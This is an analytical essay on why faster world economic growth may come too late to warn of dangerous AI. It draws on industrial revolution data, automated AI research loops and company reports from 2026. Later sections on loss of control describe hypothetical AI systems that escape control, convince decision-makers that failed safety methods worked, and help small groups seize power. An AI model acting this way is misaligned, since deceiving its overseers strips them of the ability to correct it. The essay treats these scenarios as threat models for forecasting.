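Even perfect economic accounts would show no effect from AI until people put it to use. Kokotajlo objects to the growth definitions mainly because this takes time, and AI's most dangerous effects may come sooner. He thinks forecasters should care most about the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come well before any visible disaster, perhaps when a dangerous system finishes training, though he thinks people are more likely to lose influence gradually than on a single day.

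### Two delays that need not match

Faster growth would be an effect of better AI, so it would come some time after developers build AI that can cause it. Kokotajlo compares predicting AI progress from growth trends to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures. Fusion power or space mining could in principle speed up the world economy too, but he thinks both are unlikely to do so within about twenty years.

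Better AI would also cause the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after a different delay. Anyone who expects it to come at about the same time as faster growth would have to show that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the two delays are similar. The point of no return could come before growth rises or years after, and Kokotajlo takes this uncertainty as a reason not to rely on growth.

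The argument can be written as a sum:

warning = (P + d₂) − (G + d₁)

G is the year when AI becomes able to raise growth, and d₁ is the delay before growth rises. P is the year when AI becomes able to cause a point of no return, and d₂ is the delay before it does. A negative answer means that growth rises too late to serve as a warning. The years below are invented.

| Case | G | d₁ | Growth rises | P | d₂ | Point of no return | Warning |
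|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt slowly | 2030 | 8 | 2038 | 2033 | 1 | 2034 | −4 years |
| Firms adopt quickly | 2030 | 1 | 2031 | 2033 | 1 | 2034 | 3 years |
| Both abilities arrive together | 2030 | 1 | 2031 | 2030 | 1 | 2031 | None |
| Both delays are long | 2030 | 8 | 2038 | 2033 | 10 | 2043 | 5 years |

In the first row, useful AI arrives three years before dangerous AI, as we would expect from Christiano's argument about slightly worse systems. But growth still rises four years too late to give warning. His argument is about the order in which abilities appear, so predicting when growth will rise also requires an assumption about how quickly people use them. Waiting for published accounts would delay the warning further.

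Kokotajlo suggests several reasons the delay before growth could be the longer one. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. Firms won't replace many workers with AI until it is cheaper than they are, whereas a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant adviser. Firms also have to design and test new products and build factories, often in markets where established companies have already paid those costs.

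One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so some extra growth should come before any disaster. He replies that a noticeable acceleration would require AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that those tasks might well include the ones needed for a point of no return. He told a reader that by "noticeable" he meant growth of 9% a year or more. The objection is stronger if the threshold is lower, because AI might raise world growth from 3% to 4.5% with far less automation, although a boom in poorer countries could also raise growth that much.

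### Christiano's reply

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano read the essay and still expected growth to accelerate first, because he thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Firms could then deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before developers had a substantially better one. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but didn't change his mind much.

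The reply is about d₁ and is strongest for the supplier's part of the delay. A software company can send a new version to every customer overnight, which no maker of steam engines could do. The customer's part may shrink less. A hospital that buys an AI system to plan operations still has to retrain its staff, change its records and agree on who is responsible for mistakes.

Shorter development cycles would also shorten the other delay. A government or a criminal gang can use a new version as soon as a bank can, and may have fewer rules to follow. So Christiano's reply works only if ordinary firms can adapt nearly as quickly as these groups, or if AI becomes useful to firms long before it becomes dangerous. AI might also help firms adapt, by rewriting their old software or training their staff, which would support Christiano's reply.

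Delays can change the result of the doubling test even without a disaster. Kokotajlo imagines that robots and self-driving cars take several years to spread while AI research speeds up enormously. World growth then goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though researchers would have watched weaker but very profitable systems improve for years.

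### Why output lags a new technology

Economists have studied such delays mostly through general purpose technologies like steam, electricity and computing, which begin with much room for improvement and eventually have many uses across the economy. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, points out that the excitement about electricity began in the 1880s, but its main effect on American productivity came in the 1920s. By then factory owners had learned to redesign their buildings. With electric motors, machines no longer had to stand where the shafts and belts of a single steam engine could reach them, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work.

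Reorganising takes money and time before it raises output, so productivity can fall at first and rise later, in a J-shaped curve. The fall can be a real loss, an artefact of how the accounts measure productivity, or both.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives an accounting explanation for the delay. To use a new technology well, firms invest in things that national accounts measure poorly, such as training and better procedures. Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. It adopts AI, and 10 of the workers spend a year redesigning its procedures, so sales fall to $9 million and measured productivity drops by 10%. If accountants counted the new procedures as output worth $1 million, the firm's total output would be unchanged.

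The next year all 100 workers return to their jobs and sales reach $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28%, or by only 15% if we count the procedures as output in the first year. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later. For the United States, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would put TFP 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. If that gap had built up evenly over thirty years, official TFP growth would have been about half a percentage point a year too low, which is tiny next to the thresholds in the growth definitions.

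McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found evidence that the early loss is also real. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their AI use in 2017 and 2021, and combined the answers with nearly a decade of performance data. TFP was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation increase in a plant's AI use, after allowing for many other differences between plants. A method meant to isolate the effect of AI gave a loss of about 44%. That figure applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting, and the researchers warn against treating it as typical of firms that were well prepared.

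The plants held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers, which is consistent with an expensive reorganisation. Older plants fared worst, and about half of their TFP loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Better national accounts would not remove losses like these, because the plants actually produced less from their inputs.

The gains came later for the plants that survived. Among younger plants, those with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Firms that used more AI also tended to add jobs while manufacturing employment fell. McElheran and colleagues couldn't tell exactly when the gains overtook the losses, because they didn't know what year each plant adopted AI and their performance data stopped in 2022. Much of the AI in these plants was probably prediction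 software, for tasks such as spotting faulty products in photographs, so a modern AI system that can take instructions in English might be easier to fit into a business.

### Britain's industrial revolution as a test

Most definitions of transformative AI are modeled on the industrial revolution, but the date at which Britain would have crossed a growth threshold depends on which estimates we use. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole greatly overestimated growth in the early nineteenth century because they adjusted British incomes for inflation with an unsuitable price index. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the growth estimates down. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2019) compares the estimates of the early 1980s, which still relied on Deane and Cole for the earlier years, with current ones.

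| Period | Output growth, early 1980s estimates | Output growth, Crafts and Harley in 1992 | Output growth, current estimates | TFP growth, current estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | – | 0.69% | 0.67% | 0.15% |
| 1760–1780 | 1.1% (1761–1800) | 0.64% | 0.85% | 0.05% |
| 1780–1800 | 1.1% (1761–1800) | 1.38% | 1.48% | 0.27% |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.90% | 1.62% | 0.19% |
| 1830–1856 | 2.5% (1831–1860) | – | 2.36% | 0.46% |
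| 1856–1873 | 2.2% | – | 2.38% | 1.34% |
| 1873–1913 | 1.8% | – | 1.86% | 0.68% |

On the current figures, Britain's growth rate took until the 1780s or 1790s to double from its early eighteenth-century level, and until after 1830 to triple. It never rose tenfold, and in Britain's fastest period in these figures, 1950 to 1973, it reached 3.36%, about five times the rate of 1700 to 1760. Cotra's tenfold rise is for the whole world, which started from a much lower rate.

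A threshold based on TFP would have done a little better. If the threshold is three times the TFP growth rate of 1700–1760, Britain barely meets it in 1830–1856, and if it is five times, Britain meets it only after 1856. James Watt improved the steam engine in 1769, at least sixty years before Britain met even the lower threshold.

The revisions also show how uncertain the date is. By the estimates of the early 1980s, TFP growth jumped from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% in 1801–1830. Applying the fivefold threshold to those estimates dates the change to the start of the nineteenth century, while applying it to the current figures dates it about half a century later. People living through the change could not have used the threshold, because nobody then compiled national accounts. AI forecasters have far better statistics, but they are trying to date a change to within years rather than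 decades.

Steam power shows why the acceleration took so long. Crafts calculates that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1760 and 1830. By one estimate, British national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower if Watt had never improved the engine. Britain had only about 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, compared with 1.7 million in 1870. Water power remained cheaper for most users, and the price of steam engines did not fall between 1800 and about 1840. Steam had an appreciable effect only with the railways, adding 0.24 points a year between 1830 and 1860.

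Some industries grew much faster than the economy as a whole. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew by 2,200% and iron by 350%, while most other industries grew by 40 to 200%. A visitor to a Lancashire cotton town could have seen the change long before it appeared in national output. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews the later research and again finds a gradual acceleration instead of a sudden "take-off".

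Newer technologies have spread faster, which is a point in favor of the growth definitions. Crafts reports that computing and communications equipment added 0.61 percentage points a year to US productivity growth from 1974 to 1990, more than twice what steam added in its first railway age. If the delay keeps shrinking, the British record may exaggerate how long AI will take to raise output. But the definitions can only work as a warning if the delay is shorter than the time before AI becomes dangerous, and the history of earlier technologies is no evidence of how long that will be.

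### European conquest before world growth

Kokotajlo thinks European expansion is also an example of a point of no return that came before faster growth. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. It was fairly clear by then whose culture would come to dominate the world, which it hadn't been in the year 1000. Yet world output appears to have still been on its old trend in 1700, and growth didn't really pick up until about 1850.

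Christiano once described a slow takeoff as the industrial revolution made 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years. Kokotajlo infers that events as drastic as the European conquests could happen before world growth begins to rise. He doesn't rely heavily on the analogy because it's hard to say what in it corresponds to an AI that escapes its designers' control.

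One reader objected that European growth was already remarkable by 1700. Since output then grew mainly with population, the reader compared the growth of populations:

| | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% a year | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Even the first British figure was fast for its time. Growth of 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, whereas the usual guesses are closer to 50. On this view, someone watching the right country would have had plenty of warning.

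Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, because growth should accelerate there first. He also accepted that the precedent supported his case less than he had thought. But in the world output series he used, an observer could not have recognised a new pattern of growth until about 1700, and Kokotajlo believes the point of no return had passed before then.

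The figures for Spain support Kokotajlo's argument more than the British ones do. Spain conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century and built the largest empire in the Americas, yet its population grew barely faster in 1500–1700 than in the five centuries before. Population is only a rough proxy for output, and it doesn't reflect the large amount of silver Spain gained. Still, the country that grew fastest did not do most of the early conquering, so switching from world to national output solves only part of the problem.

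### Growth and adoption by late 2026

AI systems can do far more in late 2026 than they could in 2021, most visibly in writing software. World economic growth has not risen with them, and the IMF's figures for 2025 and 2026 are still below the 2000–2019 average. Wars, debt and many other things also affect growth, so we can't tell from these figures what it would have been without AI.

In 2020, people were telling Kokotajlo that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 should also give nearly a 50% chance to world growth of 8% by 2025. How much growth below 8% should change a forecaster's estimate depends on the delay she expects between a new capability and higher output. Suppose she gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032, and thinks growth had only a 2% chance of reaching 8% by 2025 if such AI doesn't arrive by then. If she expects a short delay, and so thinks growth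 had a 90% chance of reaching 8% by 2025 if transformative AI does arrive by 2032, then growth below 8% should lower her estimate to about 9%. If she expects a long delay and puts that chance at 20%, her estimate should fall only to about 45%.

Some of AI's contribution to growth appears before anyone uses the new capability, because building data centres counts as output in the year it happens. Accountants subtract imports when they calculate a single country's output. If American companies spend $300 billion more on AI equipment than the year before, and $180 billion of that goes on chips and machines from abroad, the direct contribution to US output is $120 billion. In a $30 trillion economy, that adds 0.4 percentage points to growth, compared with 1 percentage point if all the equipment were made in the US. The other $180 billion counts as output in the countries that made the equipment,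 so the direct contribution to world output is the full $300 billion.

AI investment's contribution to growth reflects what investors hope AI will earn. Building a data centre adds the same amount to that year's output whether the centre later stands idle or helps cure a disease. Once spending stops rising, it no longer adds to growth, even if it remains very high. An early sign of AI's usefulness in the growth figures would therefore come from what adopters produce, not from the investment boom.

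Surveys of adoption measure something closer to use, but they date quickly. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of US manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021, based on a compulsory survey of about 28,500 establishments. The figure was far lower when plants were weighted by how intensively they used AI. The plants that used it tended to be large and already relied on cloud computing and software for making predictions. Chatbots were not yet popular in 2021, so the figure is a starting point from which to measure later adoption. A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a plant where one engineer tries a chatbot from a plant that runs on AI.

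At least three explanations could account for growth remaining ordinary while AI gets much better. Firms may still be reorganising to use AI, as they did with electricity. AI may already be transforming some industries while slow-growing sectors hold down total growth. Or AI may be less useful at work than its test scores suggest, because a job often requires someone to work out what the question is, whereas tests state it clearly.

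These explanations have different implications for how dangerous AI might be. If AI is less useful than it looks, ordinary growth is mildly reassuring, since an AI that can't be trusted to run an office for a week would probably also struggle to run a long sabotage campaign. If growth is ordinary because firms are slow to reorganise, or because services such as haircuts and nursing hold down the total, it isn't reassuring, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for either to change.

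Data on world output can't separate these three explanations, but studies of individual firms might. If the delay comes from reorganisation, firms that adopt AI should do worse at first and better after a few years. If it comes from slow sectors, some adopters should already produce far more at much lower prices, as cotton mills did in 1815. If AI is not very useful, firms that have used it seriously for years should look much like those that haven't. The factories that McElheran and colleagues studied fit the first pattern best, but they were using an older kind of AI, and the pattern was visible only by comparing two surveys taken four years apart.

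## Automated AI research with little effect on world output

An AI company needs less reorganising than a hospital or a factory before it can use better AI. Its staff already understand the systems and can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. If AI came to do most of the research that produces better AI, its abilities could rise quickly inside a few companies while other organisations were still retraining staff. Cunningham, Althoff and seven colleagues, including Trammell, warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that such an acceleration could outpace regulators, turn a small lead over rivals into a large one, and leave less time to make dangerous systems safe.

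### How AI research can feed on itself

In the feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. The training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

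Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, however, so each new one takes more effort. Whether the loop can speed up without more people or computing power depends on whether the feedback outweighs this growing difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to three quantities:

r × u × c > 1

- r is the return to research. If research effort rises by 1%, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by r%.
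- u is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point of capability.
- c is the number of points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms).

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from past models that c is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if u is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

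Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since said in a company survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers were probably exaggerating.

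To see what the gap between 9% and 15% means, suppose a company hires enough people to triple its research effort, which eventually triples its algorithmic efficiency. The better AI then adds to research effort, which raises efficiency again. The table shows each further gain if nothing else changes.

| Round of feedback | Each point adds 9% | Each point adds about 15% (the threshold) | Each point adds 20% |
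|---|---|---|---|
| Initial gain | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| 1 | 1.9 times | 3 times | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 3 times | 4.7 times |
| 3 | 1.2 times | 3 times | 6.2 times |

At 9% the loop dies out, but by then the original tripling has grown to a roughly twelvefold gain. So a loop that can't sustain itself may still speed up progress a good deal.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. The crossing might not be obvious. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a similar threshold. Its model implies that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can also be rapid without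 self-amplification. If people can't tell from new models' test scores at the time whether the threshold has been crossed, they are very unlikely to be able to tell from world output.

### What could make the loop fizzle

Computing power for experiments is the most discussed limit. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments, and only 10% for the final training of the models it released. Even a thousand AI researchers with good ideas will achieve little if they have too few chips to test them. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, with inconclusive results.

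Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. If that pattern holds, automated research might find many improvements that companies can't use until they have more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale only because companies were scaling up, in which case they might look for other kinds if computing power stopped growing.

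AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. The unimproved step limits the gain within a single company, just as a slow sector limits growth in the whole economy. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot picking apples, and ask how much of what agents have achieved so far is low-hanging fruit.

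AI may also improve quickly but only at certain tasks, which matters more for the growth definitions than these limits on how far it can improve. A computer can automatically check much of the work in mathematics and software, such as whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise these tasks endlessly. A computer can't check how well a care home is run in the same way. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, improvements in the abilities useful for AI research speed up further improvements in them, but this doesn't happen with the abilities useful to the wider economy. Algorithmic efficiency can then accelerate without any acceleration in output. They think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though an AI built for narrow tasks might discover something that quickly made progress broader.

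### How small AI research is beside world output

World output is now well over $100 trillion a year. AI companies don't publish their full research budgets, though Cunningham and colleagues ask them to. The amounts in the table below are therefore round assumptions, with world output set at $120 trillion. The conclusions would hold even if the research figure were several times too low.

| Yearly amount | Assumed size | Share of world output | Added to world growth if it triples within a year |
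|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending of one leading AI company | $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.08 points |
| Revenue of all AI companies | $150 billion | 0.13% | 0.25 points |
| Investment in data centres | $700 billion | 0.58% | 1.17 points |

AI companies do much of their research on chips in those data centres, so the amounts overlap and can't be added together. The last column is an upper limit because it assumes that all the extra people, chips and electricity would otherwise have been idle, when many would come from other work.

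If the company triples its research spending two years in a row, from $50 billion to $450 billion, world growth would be about 3.1% in the first year and 3.2% in the second, instead of 3%. The OECD changed its forecast for 2026 by more than either increase in three months. If five companies of the same size did this, growth would be about 3.4% and then 4.2%, and by the second year their research would take up about 1.7% of world output.

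If prices stayed the same, the company's research effort would have risen ninefold. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, this would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency ninefold, equivalent to about 14 points on Epoch's index. That is nearly the whole gap between the Claude model of February 2025 and Opus 4.8, without counting bigger training runs or any feedback. Recorded at cost, the research would have the same value whether it led to a gain of 14 points or none.

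A company can also change how it does research without spending more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI models as coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. National accounts don't record such a change. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), one in ten of its researchers used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices it charges outside customers. Even if 2,000 researchers each used $7,000 worth every day of the year, the total would be $5.1 billion, or 0.004% of world output.

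### What the companies reported in September 2026

Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale that Epoch devised. Anthropic says AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

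Anthropic reported these figures about itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Its model Claude then studied how staff did each task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. If the models tend to overrate their own contribution, the reported level of automation could be too high, although a steady bias would explain less of the rise since February.

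The index measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26% were a share of researchers' time, and Claude did that part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before and research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. People still have to review the code, and that review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

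OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

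OpenAI's other figures, also self-reported, suggest that people still do the work that is hardest to automate. Over the previous six months, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate and the supply of chips will limit progress more as other work speeds up.

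Outside estimates of how much AI helps are lower than the companies' own, but not negligible. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reported that its staff were adopting eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that each researcher's total output must have more than doubled if the code is as good as before, although some of his colleagues disagree. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts that AI's help to researchers can explain how much Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, improved on its predecessors.

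In May, outside reviewers at METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion about automated research in its February risk report. They thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because so few people took part. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. That possibility matters here because a company at 26% might be well on the way to a dangerous acceleration without ever reaching 100%.

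Writing for METR (2026) in July, two members of Cunningham's group stressed how rough their numbers are. They saw several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they could not rule out a long, rapid one. Forecasts also vary widely. In August 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, the median was 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

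### Would better models show up in sales?

Someone who defends growth as a measure could reply that an AI company whose research had accelerated would soon have a much better product to sell, customers would pay for it, and the acceleration would show up in revenue. Revenue can grow fast. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times.

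But this shows that a company's revenue is a much better signal than world output. If the tripling took Anthropic's sales from, say, $10 billion to $30 billion a year, the increase would be obvious in the company's accounts but would be less than 0.02% of world output, too little to notice.

Even AI companies' revenue could rise too late to give warning of automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. The report calls increasingly automated research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". A company that thought its next model would be far better might hold back the current one to keep the advantage to itself. It wouldn't necessarily run out of money, because investment based on expectations funds much more of AI companies'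 spending than sales do.

### Does most of AI's value lie elsewhere?

Some researchers at Epoch argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the whole economy, not from research, in which case any transformation of the economy would show up in output. A rough calculation supports them. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's 2023 study of takeoff speeds estimates that AI able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work would add about a tenth to world output, because roughly half of output goes to pay workers. With world output at $120 trillion a year, that is $12 trillion, about five times what the five companies in the example would be spending on research after tripling their budgets twice.

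That is a good reason to expect a boom at some point, but it doesn't follow that the boom would come before the danger. Davidson assumed that AI research would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In some of his simulations, AI has taken over most AI research by the time it can do 20% of work in general.

In Davidson's best-guess case, AI goes from being able to take over 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to take over all of them in 12 years if automation doesn't speed anything up, and in about 5 years if it does. The median over all his simulations is about 3 years. The simulations ignore delays in adoption, so the economic effects might come later. If ordinary firms needed three years to reorganise around AI, AI able to do all cognitive work could exist before most of the gains from the 20% stage appeared in output. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson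 relies mainly on measures of capability, and acknowledges that economic signs may appear "long after dangerous capabilities are developed".

The argument about broad automation supports using growth to confirm later that AI has become important. It would support using growth as a warning only if AI research couldn't get far until the wider economy had been automated.

### Would a shortage of chips make the loop visible?

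The loop could depend on the wider economy if better algorithms are no use without more computing power. Companies would then have to build data centres to keep research accelerating, and that construction would add to output immediately. If investment in data centres tripled two years running, from the $700 billion in the table to $6.3 trillion, world growth would rise to about 4.2% and then 6.4%, which economists would notice. Research spending might eventually outgrow what the economy can pay for, and the loop could then continue only if economic growth sped up first.

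A shortage of chips is therefore a better defense of the growth definitions than either of the other replies. But nobody could tell from growth figures whether the new chips ran research or customer service, and construction figures would show the boom sooner.

Companies that can't get more chips can also move the ones they have. When OpenAI tightened its security rules for Astra, its most advanced model, in August, the number of chips running one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A company short of chips could also move them from paying customers to its AI researchers. It has good reason to do so if research is accelerating, and new data centres are hard to get built. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. If the company moved the chips,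 its sales would fall and measured growth would be very slightly lower, while its research sped up.

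## Loss of control, attacks and seizures of power at ordinary growth

Automated research is one of several ways AI could become dangerous while world output still grows at about 3% a year. In 2020 Kokotajlo listed others to show how people might pass the point of no return before growth rose. They include AI that wins a political or military struggle, governments that keep the best technology to themselves, persuasion that damages public judgement, attacks on an enormous scale, and "unknown unknowns".

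He thought the length of the list mattered because only one of these events has to happen early. If there were five independent events, each with a 10% chance of coming before faster growth, the chance of at least one doing so would be 41%. But they aren't independent, since they all need capable AI and all become more likely if firms are slow to adopt it, so the chance would be between 10% and 41%.

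Kokotajlo also argued that if the important abilities arrive together, AI goes from weak to overwhelming too quickly for growth to give useful warning. If they arrive separately, the abilities needed to seize power may come before or after the ones that speed up the economy, so growth may still be an unreliable warning.

### What the atomic bomb cost

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or roughly $22 billion in 2008 dollars. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report to the US Congress, puts the project's share at 0.4% of US GDP and 1% of federal spending in its most expensive year. Japan surrendered a few days after the second bomb fell. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, since the Soviet Union declared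 war on Japan between the two attacks, but the bombs clearly changed what the great powers could threaten to do to one another.

Few people outside the Manhattan Project had much chance of noticing it. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to nearly unlimited funding for the project while knowing almost nothing about it.

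The national accounts would not have revealed the atomic bomb's importance either. US output grew by more than 15% in both 1942 and 1943, but the rest of the war effort caused that growth. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* estimates that four atomic devices cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, while the country spent $64 billion on tanks and $3.3 trillion on the whole war. Like the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme peaked at 0.4% of GDP, so an economist could not have told from their shares of output that one would produce a weapon that destroys cities and the other a Moon landing.

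### AI systems that escape human control

An AI system that escaped control might only need to neutralise its opponents, not defeat an army. Kokotajlo thought this would be enough because time would then be on the system's side. In 2020 those opponents were mostly a small group of researchers and bloggers. If the method meant to make the system safe had failed, the system would only have to help convince the people in charge that the method had worked and that anyone asking for more safeguards was paranoid. Plenty of respected people would probably already be arguing this.

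Several such systems might compete with one another, but he did not find this reassuring, because European empires fought each other throughout their conquests and still succeeded. He also thought people could cause the same outcome with AI that has no goals of its own. For example, a company or government project that dismissed the risks might use its latest system to win the argument about them.

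Kokotajlo's political adviser, at a million dollars a day, would cost 0.0003% of world output over a year. The price creates a problem even for Cotra's definition, because such a system would be profitable to use almost nowhere. A system could be clever enough to steer a government and still fall far short of transformative AI in her sense until it became cheaper.

A war between smaller countries could make loss of control more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how military pressure makes speed and autonomy more valuable, so armies give AI systems more information and more freedom to act. A system with hidden goals would then understand its situation better, while the people nominally in charge would be further from the decisions. If the two countries together produced 1% of world output, a change of ten percentage points in their growth would change world growth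 by 0.1 points.

### A small group that takes or keeps power

Rulers have always needed many other people's help. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders, and that a government that treats them badly risks a coup, or an uprising that they choose not to stop. AI that could monitor a population, predict protests and operate weapons would make these people less necessary. A president who wanted to ignore an election result would then need far fewer accomplices.

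If a government replaced 300,000 police and soldiers, who cost $40,000 a year each, with AI systems that cost a tenth as much, it would save $10.8 billion a year. National accounts value such services at cost, so recorded output would fall by about that much until the dismissed staff found other work. The fall would be 0.009% of world output, whereas growth-based definitions of transformative AI require output to grow faster.

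Keeping power may require much less advanced AI than seizing it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and identifies features that help authoritarian rule, such as large central stores of personal data and weak oversight. These features do not correspond closely to the type of government, and they do not require accurate or advanced AI. A system that often identifies the wrong person can still frighten people into staying at home.

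Software like that could not raise growth tenfold however widely people used it, so both Cotra's and Davidson's definitions would miss it. Karnofsky's longer definition mentions surveillance, but only as the main driver of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so one country's slide into dictatorship wouldn't qualify.

AI might also make governments harder to capture, for example by improving record-keeping and reducing corruption. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, that depends on whether officials use it mainly to help human overseers or to replace them.

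### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a slower process that needs no conspirators. Ordinary people have influence partly because they can vote and partly because economies and states depend on them. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend their rights. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, any government could be in that position, funded by taxes on AI companies.

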